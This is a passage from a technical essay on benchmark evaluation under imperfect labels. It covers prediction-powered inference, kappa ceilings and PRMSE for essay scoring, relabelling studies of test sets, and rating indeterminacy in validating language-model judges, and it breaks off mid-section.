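This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The first term is the ordinary benchmark score, and the second estimates its error. The correction is right on average even if the model repeats all of the annotators' mistakes, because each item in the subsample where this happens lowers the estimate.

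Suppose experts relabel 100 of the 253 items in JF-ICR, and under the new labels Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses a point on four items and gains a point on one. Its estimated accuracy on the 253 items falls from 0.617 to 0.587, with a standard error of about 0.017. Scoring the model on the 100 expert labels alone would give a standard error of about 0.038. To compare two models, the auditor applies the same correction to the difference between their item scores, so only items on which the models give different answers contribute.

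The same correction works for scores from language-model judges, with the judge's score in place of $s_i$. Vossler and colleagues tested it with true scores for 5% of the questions. Coverage of the true ranks was 0.889 on GPQA, 0.947 on MMLU Pro and 0.895 on Omni-MATH, far better than the bootstrap without trusted labels. But on GPQA, the corrected ranking had a correlation of only 0.773 with the true one, against 0.922 for a plain average of the judges' scores. The correction improved coverage by removing the judges' bias, but it made the ranking noisier by adding sampling error from a small subsample. An evaluator who wants to rank models that perform similarly needs to relabel more than 5% of the questions.

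None of this is enough for a class with two items. If experts relabel 100 random items from JF-ICR, the sample has a 36% chance of including neither strong refusal and a 16% chance of including both. Each relabelled item also represents 2.53 items in the benchmark. If one of the two strong refusals is sampled and the experts relabel it as a weak refusal, the corrected number of strong refusals is 2 − 2.53 = −0.53, and recall is meaningless with a negative denominator. The auditor would also have to estimate the four free entries in the strong-refusal column of the transition matrix from at most two expert labels.

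The auditor can deliberately select both recorded strong refusals for relabeling. This would show whether those two labels are right, but not whether other strong refusals are mislabeled, and a single one among the remaining 251 items would increase the class size by half. With only 253 items, experts could relabel the whole benchmark. Perfect labels would identify the recall on these items, but wouldn't make it a precise estimate of the model's recall in general. A model that finds two strong refusals out of two has a recall of 1, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1, which only more strong refusals would narrow.

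## Studies with two or more human scorers: weighted kappa and its alternatives

Testing organisations have scored essays on ordinal scales for decades, often with two people scoring the same essay independently. They therefore know roughly how much error a human score contains, and their work provides the best evidence on how weighted kappa behaves with imperfect labels.

They use classical test theory, which treats the score that rater $j$ gives to response $i$ as a true score plus an error:

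$$H_{ij}=T_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

As Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, explain, the true score is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give the response. The theory assumes that errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true score or with other raters' errors. Reliability is then the share of the variance in human scores that comes from true differences between responses:

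$$r=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Two raters are enough to estimate $r$. Their errors are unrelated, so the covariance between their scores is the true variance $\sigma_T^2$, and half the average squared difference between their scores is the error variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Two raters were too few for the Dawid-Skene model because it requires estimating a whole transition matrix for each rater, while classical test theory requires only one error variance.

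Classical test theory also uses a weaker standard of truth, since a true score is the average score raters would give, whereas a true label depends on the rubric. If every rater mistakes a polite evasion for a weak commitment, that error becomes part of the true score, so reliability can be close to 1 even when the labels are systematically wrong.

### The highest kappa a model can reach

Quadratic weighted kappa is the standard metric in essay scoring, and it has a simple form in these terms. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the model's score $M$ and the human score $H$. The disagreement expected by chance is the same quantity with the covariance set to zero. One minus their ratio is

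$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(M,H)}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+(\mu_M-\mu_H)^2}$$

Suppose that a model predicts every true score exactly and the evaluator compares it with one human rater. The covariance is $\sigma_T^2$, the model's variance is also $\sigma_T^2$, the rater's variance is $\sigma_T^2/r$ and the means are equal, so

$$\kappa=\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_T^2/r}=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With a reliability of 0.70, this perfect model gets a kappa of 0.82. Two human raters with equal error variances have a kappa of $r$ with each other, here 0.70. A model can therefore agree with a human much better than another human does and still be far from perfect. A model whose kappa stops rising at 0.82 may already be perfect.

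A model can score slightly above 0.82 by stretching its predictions away from the mean until their variance matches that of the human scores. Kappa then rises to $\sqrt r$, or 0.84, even though nearly every prediction is now further from the true score.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling for the more common case in which the label is the average of two raters' scores. Averaging halves the error variance and raises the reliability from $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. (This happens to be the same expression as the kappa of a perfect model against one rater.) Uto's ideal model may stretch its predictions to match the labels, so its ceiling is the square root of the new reliability, or 0.91 when $r$ is 0.70. Uto also calculates a "human-like" ceiling, which is the kappa that a model with as much error as one human rater would reach against the same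 averages:

$$\kappa_{\text{human-like}}=\sqrt{r\cdot\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With $r=0.70$ this is 0.76. It is higher than the 0.70 between two raters because an average of two scores contains less error than either score alone.

To check the first ceiling, Uto simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two raters who made random errors. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points before rounding, the kappa between the true scores and the rounded average of the two raters' scores was 0.890. The ceiling estimated from the raters' scores alone was 0.901, and the kappa between the two raters was only 0.683. Uto then computed both ceilings for two real datasets, ASAP and ELLIPSE. ASAP contains school essays on eight set topics. ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, scored separately on six traits such as grammar and cohesion.

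| Average quadratic kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT, an older and small language model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Ceiling for a perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |

The stronger systems are NPCR on ASAP and MTAA on ELLIPSE. Their figures come from other experiments with somewhat different labels or test sets, so the comparison with the ceilings is rough. The comparison suggests that both systems perform better than a single human rater but are well short of perfect.

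On ELLIPSE, BERT agrees with the labels slightly less than a single human rater would. Its agreement of 0.538 is higher than the 0.501 between two human raters, but BERT is scored against the average of two raters, and a single human would reach 0.577 against that average. BERT's correlation with the labels is 0.571, almost exactly what a human rater's would be, so most of the gap between 0.538 and 0.577 arises because the mean or spread of BERT's scores doesn't match that of the labels.

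Fixed pass marks for kappa don't account for how reliable the human raters are. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe 0.70 as the generally accepted minimum and 0.80 as the target for operational use in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*. A single rater's reliability on ELLIPSE is about 0.50, so a model that predicted every true score exactly would get a kappa of 0.67 against that rater, which is below the minimum.

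The ceiling is probably not a problem for JF-ICR. The labels have a variance of 0.566, calculated from the class counts. If the two annotators disagreed by one step on 7.4% of items (the rate estimated earlier from their kappa) and agreed on the rest, the error variance is 0.037 and one annotator's reliability is about 0.93. A perfect model would then have a quadratic kappa of about 0.97. This estimate doesn't account for misreadings that both annotators share.

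Shared misreadings also make Uto's ceilings hard to interpret. Uto warns that if raters are biased in the same direction, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias, and the real ceiling for an ideal model may be lower than the formula gives. But a model trained on the raters' scores would probably learn their bias, and the lower ceiling would then not apply to it.

### Random scoring error can reverse a kappa ranking

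Even purely random errors in the human scores can change how models rank, because they don't lower every model's kappa by the same factor. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and all means are equal. A cautious model has a covariance of 0.5 with the true scores and a variance of 0.4, and a bold model has a covariance of 0.75 and a variance of 1.15. Against the true scores, the cautious model's kappa is 2 × 0.5/(0.4 + 1) = 0.714, and the bold model's is 2 × 0.75/(1.15 + 1) = 0.698.

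Suppose the true scores are replaced with those of a human rater whose errors have a variance of 0.5. The covariances stay the same because the errors are unrelated to the models, but both denominators grow by 0.5.

| Metric | Cautious model | Bold model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, true scores | 0.714 | 0.698 | Cautious |
| Kappa, human scores | 0.526 | 0.566 | Bold |
| Mean squared error, true scores | 0.40 | 0.65 | Cautious |
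| Mean squared error, human scores | 0.90 | 1.15 | Cautious |
| Correlation, true scores | 0.791 | 0.699 | Cautious |
| Correlation, human scores | 0.645 | 0.571 | Cautious |

Adding 0.5 increases a denominator of 1.4 proportionally more than one of 2.15, so the cautious model's kappa falls more. The models' order reverses once the error variance exceeds 0.1, which corresponds to a reliability below 0.91. Single human essay scores are usually less reliable than that. However, this reversal depends on the two models having nearly equal kappas, and the same amount of noise would not reverse a much larger lead.

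Mean squared error and correlation both keep the models in order, because rater error adds the same 0.5 to both mean squared errors and multiplies both correlations by $\sqrt r$. If some responses have two human scores, an evaluator who wants to keep using kappa can estimate the error variance from them and subtract it from the denominator, which restores 0.714 and 0.698. Alternatively, the evaluator can rescale every model's scores to the mean and variance of the human scores, which makes kappa equal to the correlation. Rescaling suits essay-scoring systems that output decimals, but not a language model that chooses one of five categories on JF-ICR, because stretching its answers and rounding them back would change which category it chose.

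### PRMSE: comparing models with the true score

Researchers at ETS (Educational Testing Service), a large American testing organisation, proposed replacing kappa with a metric that estimates agreement with the true scores directly. They call it the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

$$\text{PRMSE}=1-\frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\sigma_T^2}$$

The numerator is the model's error, and the denominator is the error of giving every response the average score. A perfect model gets 1, a model that does only as well as the average gets 0, and a worse model gets a negative value. Tian and colleagues cite a result of −0.62 for language models that graded short answers without example answers.

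Nobody observes $T$, but the two quantities in the formula don't require it. With one human score for each response, the calculation for the cautious model goes as follows:

1. Take the responses that two people scored and average the squared differences between their scores. Here the average is 1.0. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, so the error variance is 0.5.
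2. Subtract this from the variance of the human scores. The result, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, is the variance of the true scores.
3. Subtract it from the model's mean squared error against the human scores as well: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.4/1.0 = 0.60.

The same calculation gives 0.35 for the bold model. If the model's error is measured against an average of two scores, the third step subtracts only half the error variance. For data in which some responses have two scores and the rest have one, Loukina and colleagues give a formula that weights each response by its number of scores.

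Double scoring turns an unidentified score into an identified one, but it requires assuming that the raters' errors are unrelated and accepting the narrower idea of truth that comes with that assumption.

Loukina and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. They generated 10,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6, 25 scoring systems of varying quality, and 200 human raters in four groups, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. One good system explained 80% of the variance in true scores. Its $R^2$ against the average of two human raters (the same quantity as PRMSE, but with human scores in place of true ones) ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

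They then gave each system its own pair of raters, as happens when research groups test on different datasets. Kappa, correlation and $R^2$ still identified the worst systems but mixed up the order of the better ones. A common correction, which compares a system's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other, also failed, ranking some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones. PRMSE recovered the correct order.

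When all systems faced the same pair of raters, every metric ranked them correctly, and Loukina and colleagues conclude that PRMSE doesn't affect the results on a shared benchmark. That holds for rankings by mean squared error or $R^2$, but not always for rankings by kappa. The cautious and bold models have the same rater, yet PRMSE ranks them in the opposite order to kappa. The simulation couldn't have revealed this, because every simulated system was the true score plus random noise. All the systems therefore had the same covariance with the true scores, and the better ones had less variance. Kappa always ranks such systems correctly. Real models also differ in how far they pull their scores towards the middle, which produces the reversal.

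### How many double scores, and under what assumptions

The estimate depends on the number of double-scored responses, whatever share of the dataset they make up. Loukina and colleagues recomputed PRMSE for one good system with 50 pairs of raters from each group. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was:

| Correlation between raters | 100 double-scored responses | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
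|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

They recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. An estimate above 1 suggests that too few responses were double-scored. JF-ICR has only 253 items, so even if both annotators' labels were available for every item, error in estimating the true variance could produce differences of several hundredths between models. This error would not change the order of models scored on the same items, because the correction is the same for all of them.

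The double-scored responses must be a random sample, and many raters should share the work so that one harsh rater doesn't distort the scores. Loukina and colleagues also assume that a rater's error doesn't depend on the item, and leave open what happens if some items are harder. The subtraction should still work then, because the formula uses only the average error variance, which a random double-scored sample estimates. But it misses errors that raters share on hard items, because two raters who make the same mistake show no difference in their scores.

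PRMSE also treats the categories as evenly spaced numbers. It removes random scoring error from a comparison, but it cannot show whether the step from refusal to neutral is longer than the step from neutral to commitment.

### What counts as a high enough PRMSE

PRMSE had no customary pass mark like the 0.70 used for kappa. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) tried to find one by examining how worse automated scores would affect pupils' results. They used an English test that 11,532 pupils had taken and picked one writing item, marked from 0 to 2, on which an automated scorer had a PRMSE of 0.986. They made these scores worse by adding noise, shifting the mean or changing the spread, and recalculated the pupils' results each time.

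On a shortened version of the test, replacing human scores with the original automated ones changed pupils' results by 7.9 points (root mean square). Adding enough noise to the automated scores to lower PRMSE to 0.464 increased the change to 16.7 points, more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the results. But scores with similar PRMSE values could affect results quite differently. When a shift in the mean lowered PRMSE to 0.661, 92.2% of pupils kept the performance level they had under human scoring, compared with 98.7% when an exaggerated spread lowered it to 0.678.

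Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding automated scores with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports them. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider how much the item counts and what depends on the result. They acknowledge that one item is a narrow basis. The thresholds also concern the item's effect on a pupil's total score, so they don't carry over to a benchmark that ranks models.

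Their experiment also shows that tuning a model for kappa can make it worse by PRMSE. Rescaling the automated scores to match the mean and spread of the human scores raised kappa from 0.896 to 0.900 but lowered PRMSE from 0.986 to 0.980. Both changes are tiny because human and automated scores agreed so well on this item, and they would be larger with noisier raters.

They mention another item with a kappa of 0.86, almost no difference in means and a PRMSE of only 0.25, as a warning that the two metrics can conflict. These figures can't all describe the same scores. With equal means, a kappa of 0.86 implies an $R^2$ of at least 0.43, and correcting for rater error can only raise it. The figures probably came from different samples, or from rounded and unrounded versions of the scores. An auditor who finds such a conflict should check the data before choosing between the metrics.

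### Ratings of classroom teaching

Teaching quality is harder to score than an essay, and observers often disagree about it. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) built custom language models that use sentence embeddings to rate teaching from classroom transcripts. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with the human ratings than the average human rater's did.

When ratings are unreliable, a model can correlate with a rater more highly than a second rater does without being very good. If $r$ is the reliability of a single rating and $c$ is the model's correlation with the true scores, the model's correlation with one rater is $c\sqrt r$, while two raters have a correlation of $r$ with each other. The model's correlation is therefore higher whenever $c$ is above $\sqrt r$. At a reliability of 0.25, $c$ only has to be above 0.5, and a model with a correlation of 0.5 explains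 only a quarter of the variance in true scores between lessons.

Hardy's other result, that the models' aggregate scores were associated with how much students learned, therefore matters more. Student learning is evidence from outside the ratings, so it could expose an error that all the raters share. General-purpose language models did less well in a later study by Hardy and Kim (2026), which tested leading models on schoolteaching tasks. The models' behaviour on different tasks correlated more strongly with other models' behaviour than with expert humans' behaviour on the target tasks, and their shared biases aligned poorly with measures of teaching quality.

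This is a reason not to use two language models in place of two human raters when estimating reliability. In classical test theory, everything two raters have in common counts as true score. Two models with the same bias would appear highly reliable, and a third model with that bias would then score higher on PRMSE.

### When nearly every answer gets the same score

Reliability and kappa also depend on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose two raters judge answers as good or bad, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), regardless of how many are good. If half the answers are good, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. If 95% are good, each rater calls 86% of all the answers good, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa drops to 0.25.

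The raters are as careful as before, but the true variance has shrunk while the error variance hasn't, so error makes up more of the remaining variation in their scores. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement gets smaller when one class dominates.

| Raters | Share of good answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
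| Two careful raters | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two careful raters | 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| One careful rater, one who always says "good" | 95% | 86% | 0 | 0.84 |

The last row shows why raw agreement is unreliable. A rater who never reads the answers agrees with the careful rater more often than a second careful rater does. AC1 is also higher for the rater who doesn't read, and only kappa reveals the problem.

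This dispute had practical consequences for *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026), which tested whether reorganising a 709-page knowledge base would make an AI agent's answers cheaper without making them worse. The language model GPT-5 graded 960 answers from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria. Cochran graded 144 of them without knowing which version of the knowledge base had produced them. Under the preregistered plan, if the kappa between Cochran and GPT-5 was below 0.60, Cochran would revise the rubric or the judge and have all the answers graded again.

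| Criterion | Weighted kappa | AC1 | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.83 | 85% | 99% |
| Completeness | 0.56 | 0.77 | 81% | 100% |
| Citations | 0.10 | 0.44 | 56% | 96% |
| Padding | 0.13 | 0.32 | 49% | 92% |
| All four | 0.23 | 0.60 | 68% | 97% |

Cochran argues that kappa is misleading for correctness and completeness, where most answers scored near the top of the scale. The high exact agreement supports this, at least as an account of how carefully the two graders worked. For citations and padding, Cochran accepts that the disagreement was real. The human grades were about half a point more lenient on both. For example, GPT-5 graded citations on whether they directly supported the claim beside them, while Cochran was satisfied if the link worked and the answer was responsive.

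The opposite reading is that the raw figures overstate the graders' reliability. On a scale from 0 to 2, someone who gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point, so 97% agreement within one point means very little. The human and the model agreed on 85% of the correctness grades, but a kappa of 0.30 means that they agreed only weakly on which answers were faulty. Either grader would therefore be of little use in a benchmark that depends on finding those answers.

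Both readings are right about different things, and which one matters depends on how the scores are used. Cochran wanted to compare the average quality of two versions, and random grading errors largely cancel in an average. A low kappa caused by skewed scores makes the comparison noisier, but not necessarily biased. Disagreement about what deserves a good grade is more serious, because it can change which version wins.

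In this study, the reorganised version scored 0.01 points higher out of 8 on all four criteria together, which passes a test that allows a loss of 0.5. On correctness and completeness alone, where the graders agreed better, it scored 0.18 lower out of 4, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.05 lower. If the allowed loss is scaled down to 0.25 for the shorter scale, this result fails the test because the interval includes larger losses. Higher scores on citations and padding, the two criteria on which the graders disagreed most, offset the loss in the total.

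Cochran didn't have the answers regraded, and disclosed this as a departure from the plan. One stated reason was that GPT-5 wasn't told which version it was grading, so a new rubric would mainly have changed the general level of the citation and padding grades. That is plausible, but one version produced less padding, so a stricter definition of padding could also have affected the two versions differently, and only regrading would have shown whether it did.

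*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language-model judges favour their own answers, reports a similar pattern among people. Its three annotators gave the same score in 81% of cases, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, averaged only 0.28. The study attributes the gap to skewed scores and adds that, on a random set of 210 answers, the annotators matched the labels of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average. However, accuracy, like raw agreement, can be high simply because one label is common. If nine in ten of those answers had the same label, an annotator could score 90% by always choosing it. The share of rare labels that the annotators got right would be better evidence that they had read the answers.

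## What relabelling of benchmarks has found

Someone has to recheck a benchmark's items to find out how many labels are wrong, whether models repeat the annotators' mistakes, and whether correcting the labels would change the ranking, because none of this can be derived mathematically. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this for ten widely used test sets of images, texts and sounds in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

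One of the ten test sets has 50 million drawings, so the researchers could not check every item. Instead, they ran a classifier on each set and flagged the items where it confidently predicted a class other than the recorded one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, and chose the recorded label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five kept the recorded label. About half of the flagged items were errors, and the error rate averaged 3.3% over the ten sets.

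| Test set | Content | Errors | Errors with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 5.85% | 3.18% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos, 256 classes | 1.54% | 0.74% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | 2.86% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% | 5.67% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% | 0.29% |
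| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% | 1.61% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | – |

The last column, calculated from their counts, includes only items where a majority of workers chose the alternative label. On the remaining items, the workers were split, or thought that both labels fitted or that neither did. The usual "error rate" therefore combines labels that are plainly wrong with items that may have no single right label.

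These rates are also lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,000 random unflagged images and 934 flagged ones, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5. The experts found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which raises the estimate from about 6% to about 20%. Most of the increase comes from images where the given label and another label both fit. These made up 9.1% of the unflagged images, while another label was clearly better in only 3.2%. If we weight flagged and unflagged images by how common they are, roughly 5% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong and roughly another 10% name one of two things in the picture.

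Two of the ten sets come from ordinal ratings, and both leave out the ratings most likely to be ambiguous. Amazon reviews carry one to five stars, but Northcutt and colleagues dropped those with two or four because they were too hard to tell from one and five. IMDB counts scores up to 4 out of 10 as negative and scores from 7 as positive, and leaves out those in between. Even so, the workers reached no majority on 59% of the Amazon reviews that counted as errors and on 76% of the IMDB ones. The table's error rates for these two sets don't cover a full ordinal scale, where the rate is probably higher.

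### The order of the models before and after correction

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking hardly changed. But on the 1,428 corrected images alone, the correction nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

To find how common mislabelled images would have to be to change the overall ranking, they simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images at random. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 once originally mislabelled images make up 9% of the test set, compared with 2.9% in the real set. At that point the other images are ten times as numerous, so ResNet-18's accuracy lead on the mislabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest. The calculation assumes that the additional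 errors in a noisier dataset would resemble those already found in ImageNet, which an auditor would have to check.

### Do models repeat the annotators' mistakes?

The reversal on the corrected images is evidence that label errors are not independent of the models. If they were, a model would be as accurate on the mislabelled images of each class as on the others, and the best models overall would normally be the best on the mislabelled images too. NASNet-large, one of the best overall, was among the worst on them. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the annotators' systematic errors from the training labels, and that researchers chose the newer designs partly by their scores on the uncorrected test labels.

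Both explanations are plausible, but some of the reversal is arithmetic. On a mislabelled image, a model can match the original label or the corrected one but not both, so a model that matches many originals has fewer chances to match corrections. The method may also have contributed. For ImageNet, a ResNet-50 flagged the images and supplied the alternative labels that workers could accept, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd against the corrected labels. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers replaced the recorded label with the suggested one 24.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for experts, who more often said that neither label fitted. Northcutt and colleagues saw the same reversal among 13 CIFAR-10 models, but on only 18 corrected images.

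A more recent study also seems to show shared errors. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) had a language model write 1,065 test items with their labels. They used these to test Laya, a small network that picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A language model from another family labelled the same items without seeing the recorded labels and agreed with 96.5% of them. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 disputed items and 12.2% of the others.

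A wrong label makes a correct answer look wrong, so we have to check which answers Laya gave before concluding that the labels and the model are wrong on the same items. Khan and Misri report that Laya's accuracy rises from 86.9% to 88.0% if either label counts as correct, a gain of about 12 items. On the 37 disputed items, Laya's answer therefore matched the recorded label about 22 times, the second labeller's answer about 12 times and neither about 3 times.

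If the recorded labels are right on all 37 items, these were harder for Laya. If the second labeller is right on all 37, Laya repeated 22 labelling errors, perhaps because its training data came from the same generator. The counts also fit independent errors. If the recorded labels are wrong on 12 of the items and right on 25, Laya would, at its usual accuracy of 88%, give the true answer on about 11 of the 12 and 22 of the 25, which almost exactly matches the observed counts. Someone would have to relabel the 37 items reliably to tell these explanations apart.

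The same study includes an ordinal task, a three-level urgency scale, in which the two labellers differed on 4 of 78 items. Four disagreements are far too few to measure a transition matrix. Language models wrote all the labels, so Khan and Misri warn that their results are not evidence about human annotators.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how people mislabel images, though from training labels. It uses CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which 40% of the images have wrong human labels and the original classes are known. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five similar ones. Of the wrong human labels, 35% are another class in the right group, compared with about 4% if annotators had picked wrong classes at random. Such errors can still be independent of the models, but they are not spread evenly over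 the wrong classes, so exact accuracy is no longer guaranteed to rank models correctly.

### Wrong labels and models near the ceiling

A few wrong labels matter little when models make many mistakes of their own. They matter a great deal when the models are nearly perfect. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and that a model with true accuracy $a$ never matches a wrong label. Its recorded accuracy is then $(1-e)a$, and the share of its apparent mistakes that are really the benchmark's mistakes is

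$$\frac{e\,a}{1-(1-e)\,a}$$

With 3% of the labels wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Apparent mistakes due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 4% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% |

Wrong labels also make differences between top models hard to see. If one model has a true error rate of 1% and another of 2%, their recorded error rates are 4.0% and 4.9%, so the better model appears to make only a fifth fewer mistakes when it actually makes half as many. A model can score above 97% on this benchmark only by matching wrong labels, and a recorded accuracy of 98.5% would mean it had matched at least half of them.

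Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors in the reference solutions for their own benchmark, *TheoPhysEval*. It contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer and most of them about a day's work or less for a world expert. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right in every case. With only 50 problems, each wrong solution lowers a correct model's score by two percentage points, so three would have put Astra at 46, level with Opus's final score.

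A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer by luck on this benchmark, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. A lucky match is much more likely on a five-point scale. A model and an expert could also make the same mistake in physics, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

### Checking only where a model disagrees

*TheoPhysEval* rechecked problems that Astra appeared to get wrong. If an expert and Astra had made the same error, the problem would have counted as solved and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Corrections found this way can raise Astra's score but can't lower it.

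*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) has a similar design. Its researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to look for errors in the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. They confirmed the few errors it found and corrected the set before scoring a Gemini agent on it. The corrections were worth making, since apparently nobody had publicly pointed out these errors. But any error that Gemini would also have made was likely to survive the review and raise the agent's score.

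We can see how much this might matter with a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 40 of them mislabelled. Models A and B have the same recorded score. On the mislabelled items, each gives the true answer 20 times and repeats the wrong label 20 times, and they are both right on 10. The effect of correcting the labels depends on which items experts review:

| Items reviewed | Wrong labels found | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
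|---|---|---|---|
| Those where A disagrees with the label | 20 | +20 | 0 |
| Those where A or B disagrees with the label | 30 | +10 | +10 |
| All | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The models are equally good, but reviewing only A's disagreements puts A two percentage points ahead and halves the estimated error rate, from 4% to 2%. Reviewing both models' disagreements restores the tie. This works in general for exact accuracy, because both models gave the recorded label on every unreviewed item, and items with identical answers can't change the gap. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is ahead can therefore skip those items, provided that the experts judge the others correctly and don't know which model gave which answer. The scores remain too high, by 10 items in this example, and correcting them requires a random sample of the whole benchmark.

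Automatic searches for wrong labels have a blind spot that matters especially on ordinal scales. Li and colleagues flag a training example when the changes it would make to a trained network look more like those of another class. The share of examples flagged relates to the true error rate by

$$\text{share flagged}=\text{true error rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

where recall and precision treat wrong labels as the class to be found. On CIFAR-100N, the method found 54% of the wrong labels from a different group of classes but only 28% of those from the right group. With nearly perfect precision, a recall of 28% would turn a true error rate of 10% into a reading of about 3%. A search of this kind would therefore miss many of the one-step errors that are typical of ordinal labels.

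### Items with more than one defensible label

Relabelling assumes that each item has a single right label, but one ImageNet image in ten shows two labelled things and so has no single right label. Even physics problems can lack a single right answer. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues noticed that two of their prompts did not specify a convention, and they extended the answer key to accept the conventions that the tested models had used. A later model that uses another legitimate convention would be marked down unless someone extends the key again.

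Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study rating indeterminacy in the validation of language-model judges, which evaluators usually select by how well they agree with human ratings. Indeterminacy can exist within a single rater, who may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment because the context is missing or the instructions are vague. Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters instead tick every label they find reasonable, and they call the ticked labels a response set.

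Forced choices don't determine the response sets. Suppose 50 of 100 raters call a comment toxic. These 50 may accept only "toxic" and the other 50 only "not toxic". Or all 100 may accept both and choose at random. The share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the recorded ratings are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the response sets only if the task offers a separate option for every possible set, for example by adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" with an instruction about when to use it. A five-point scale has 31 possible sets. If raters hesitate only between neighbouring categories, nine options are enough, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the four neighbouring pairs.

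The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the most extreme case was toxicity, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice and Mistral Small, the best judge by response sets, ranked seventh.

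The toxicity result is less secure than it sounds. The underlying dataset contains only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In an analysis with five judges, they varied this share and measured how often a judge's decision to filter a comment matched the human one:

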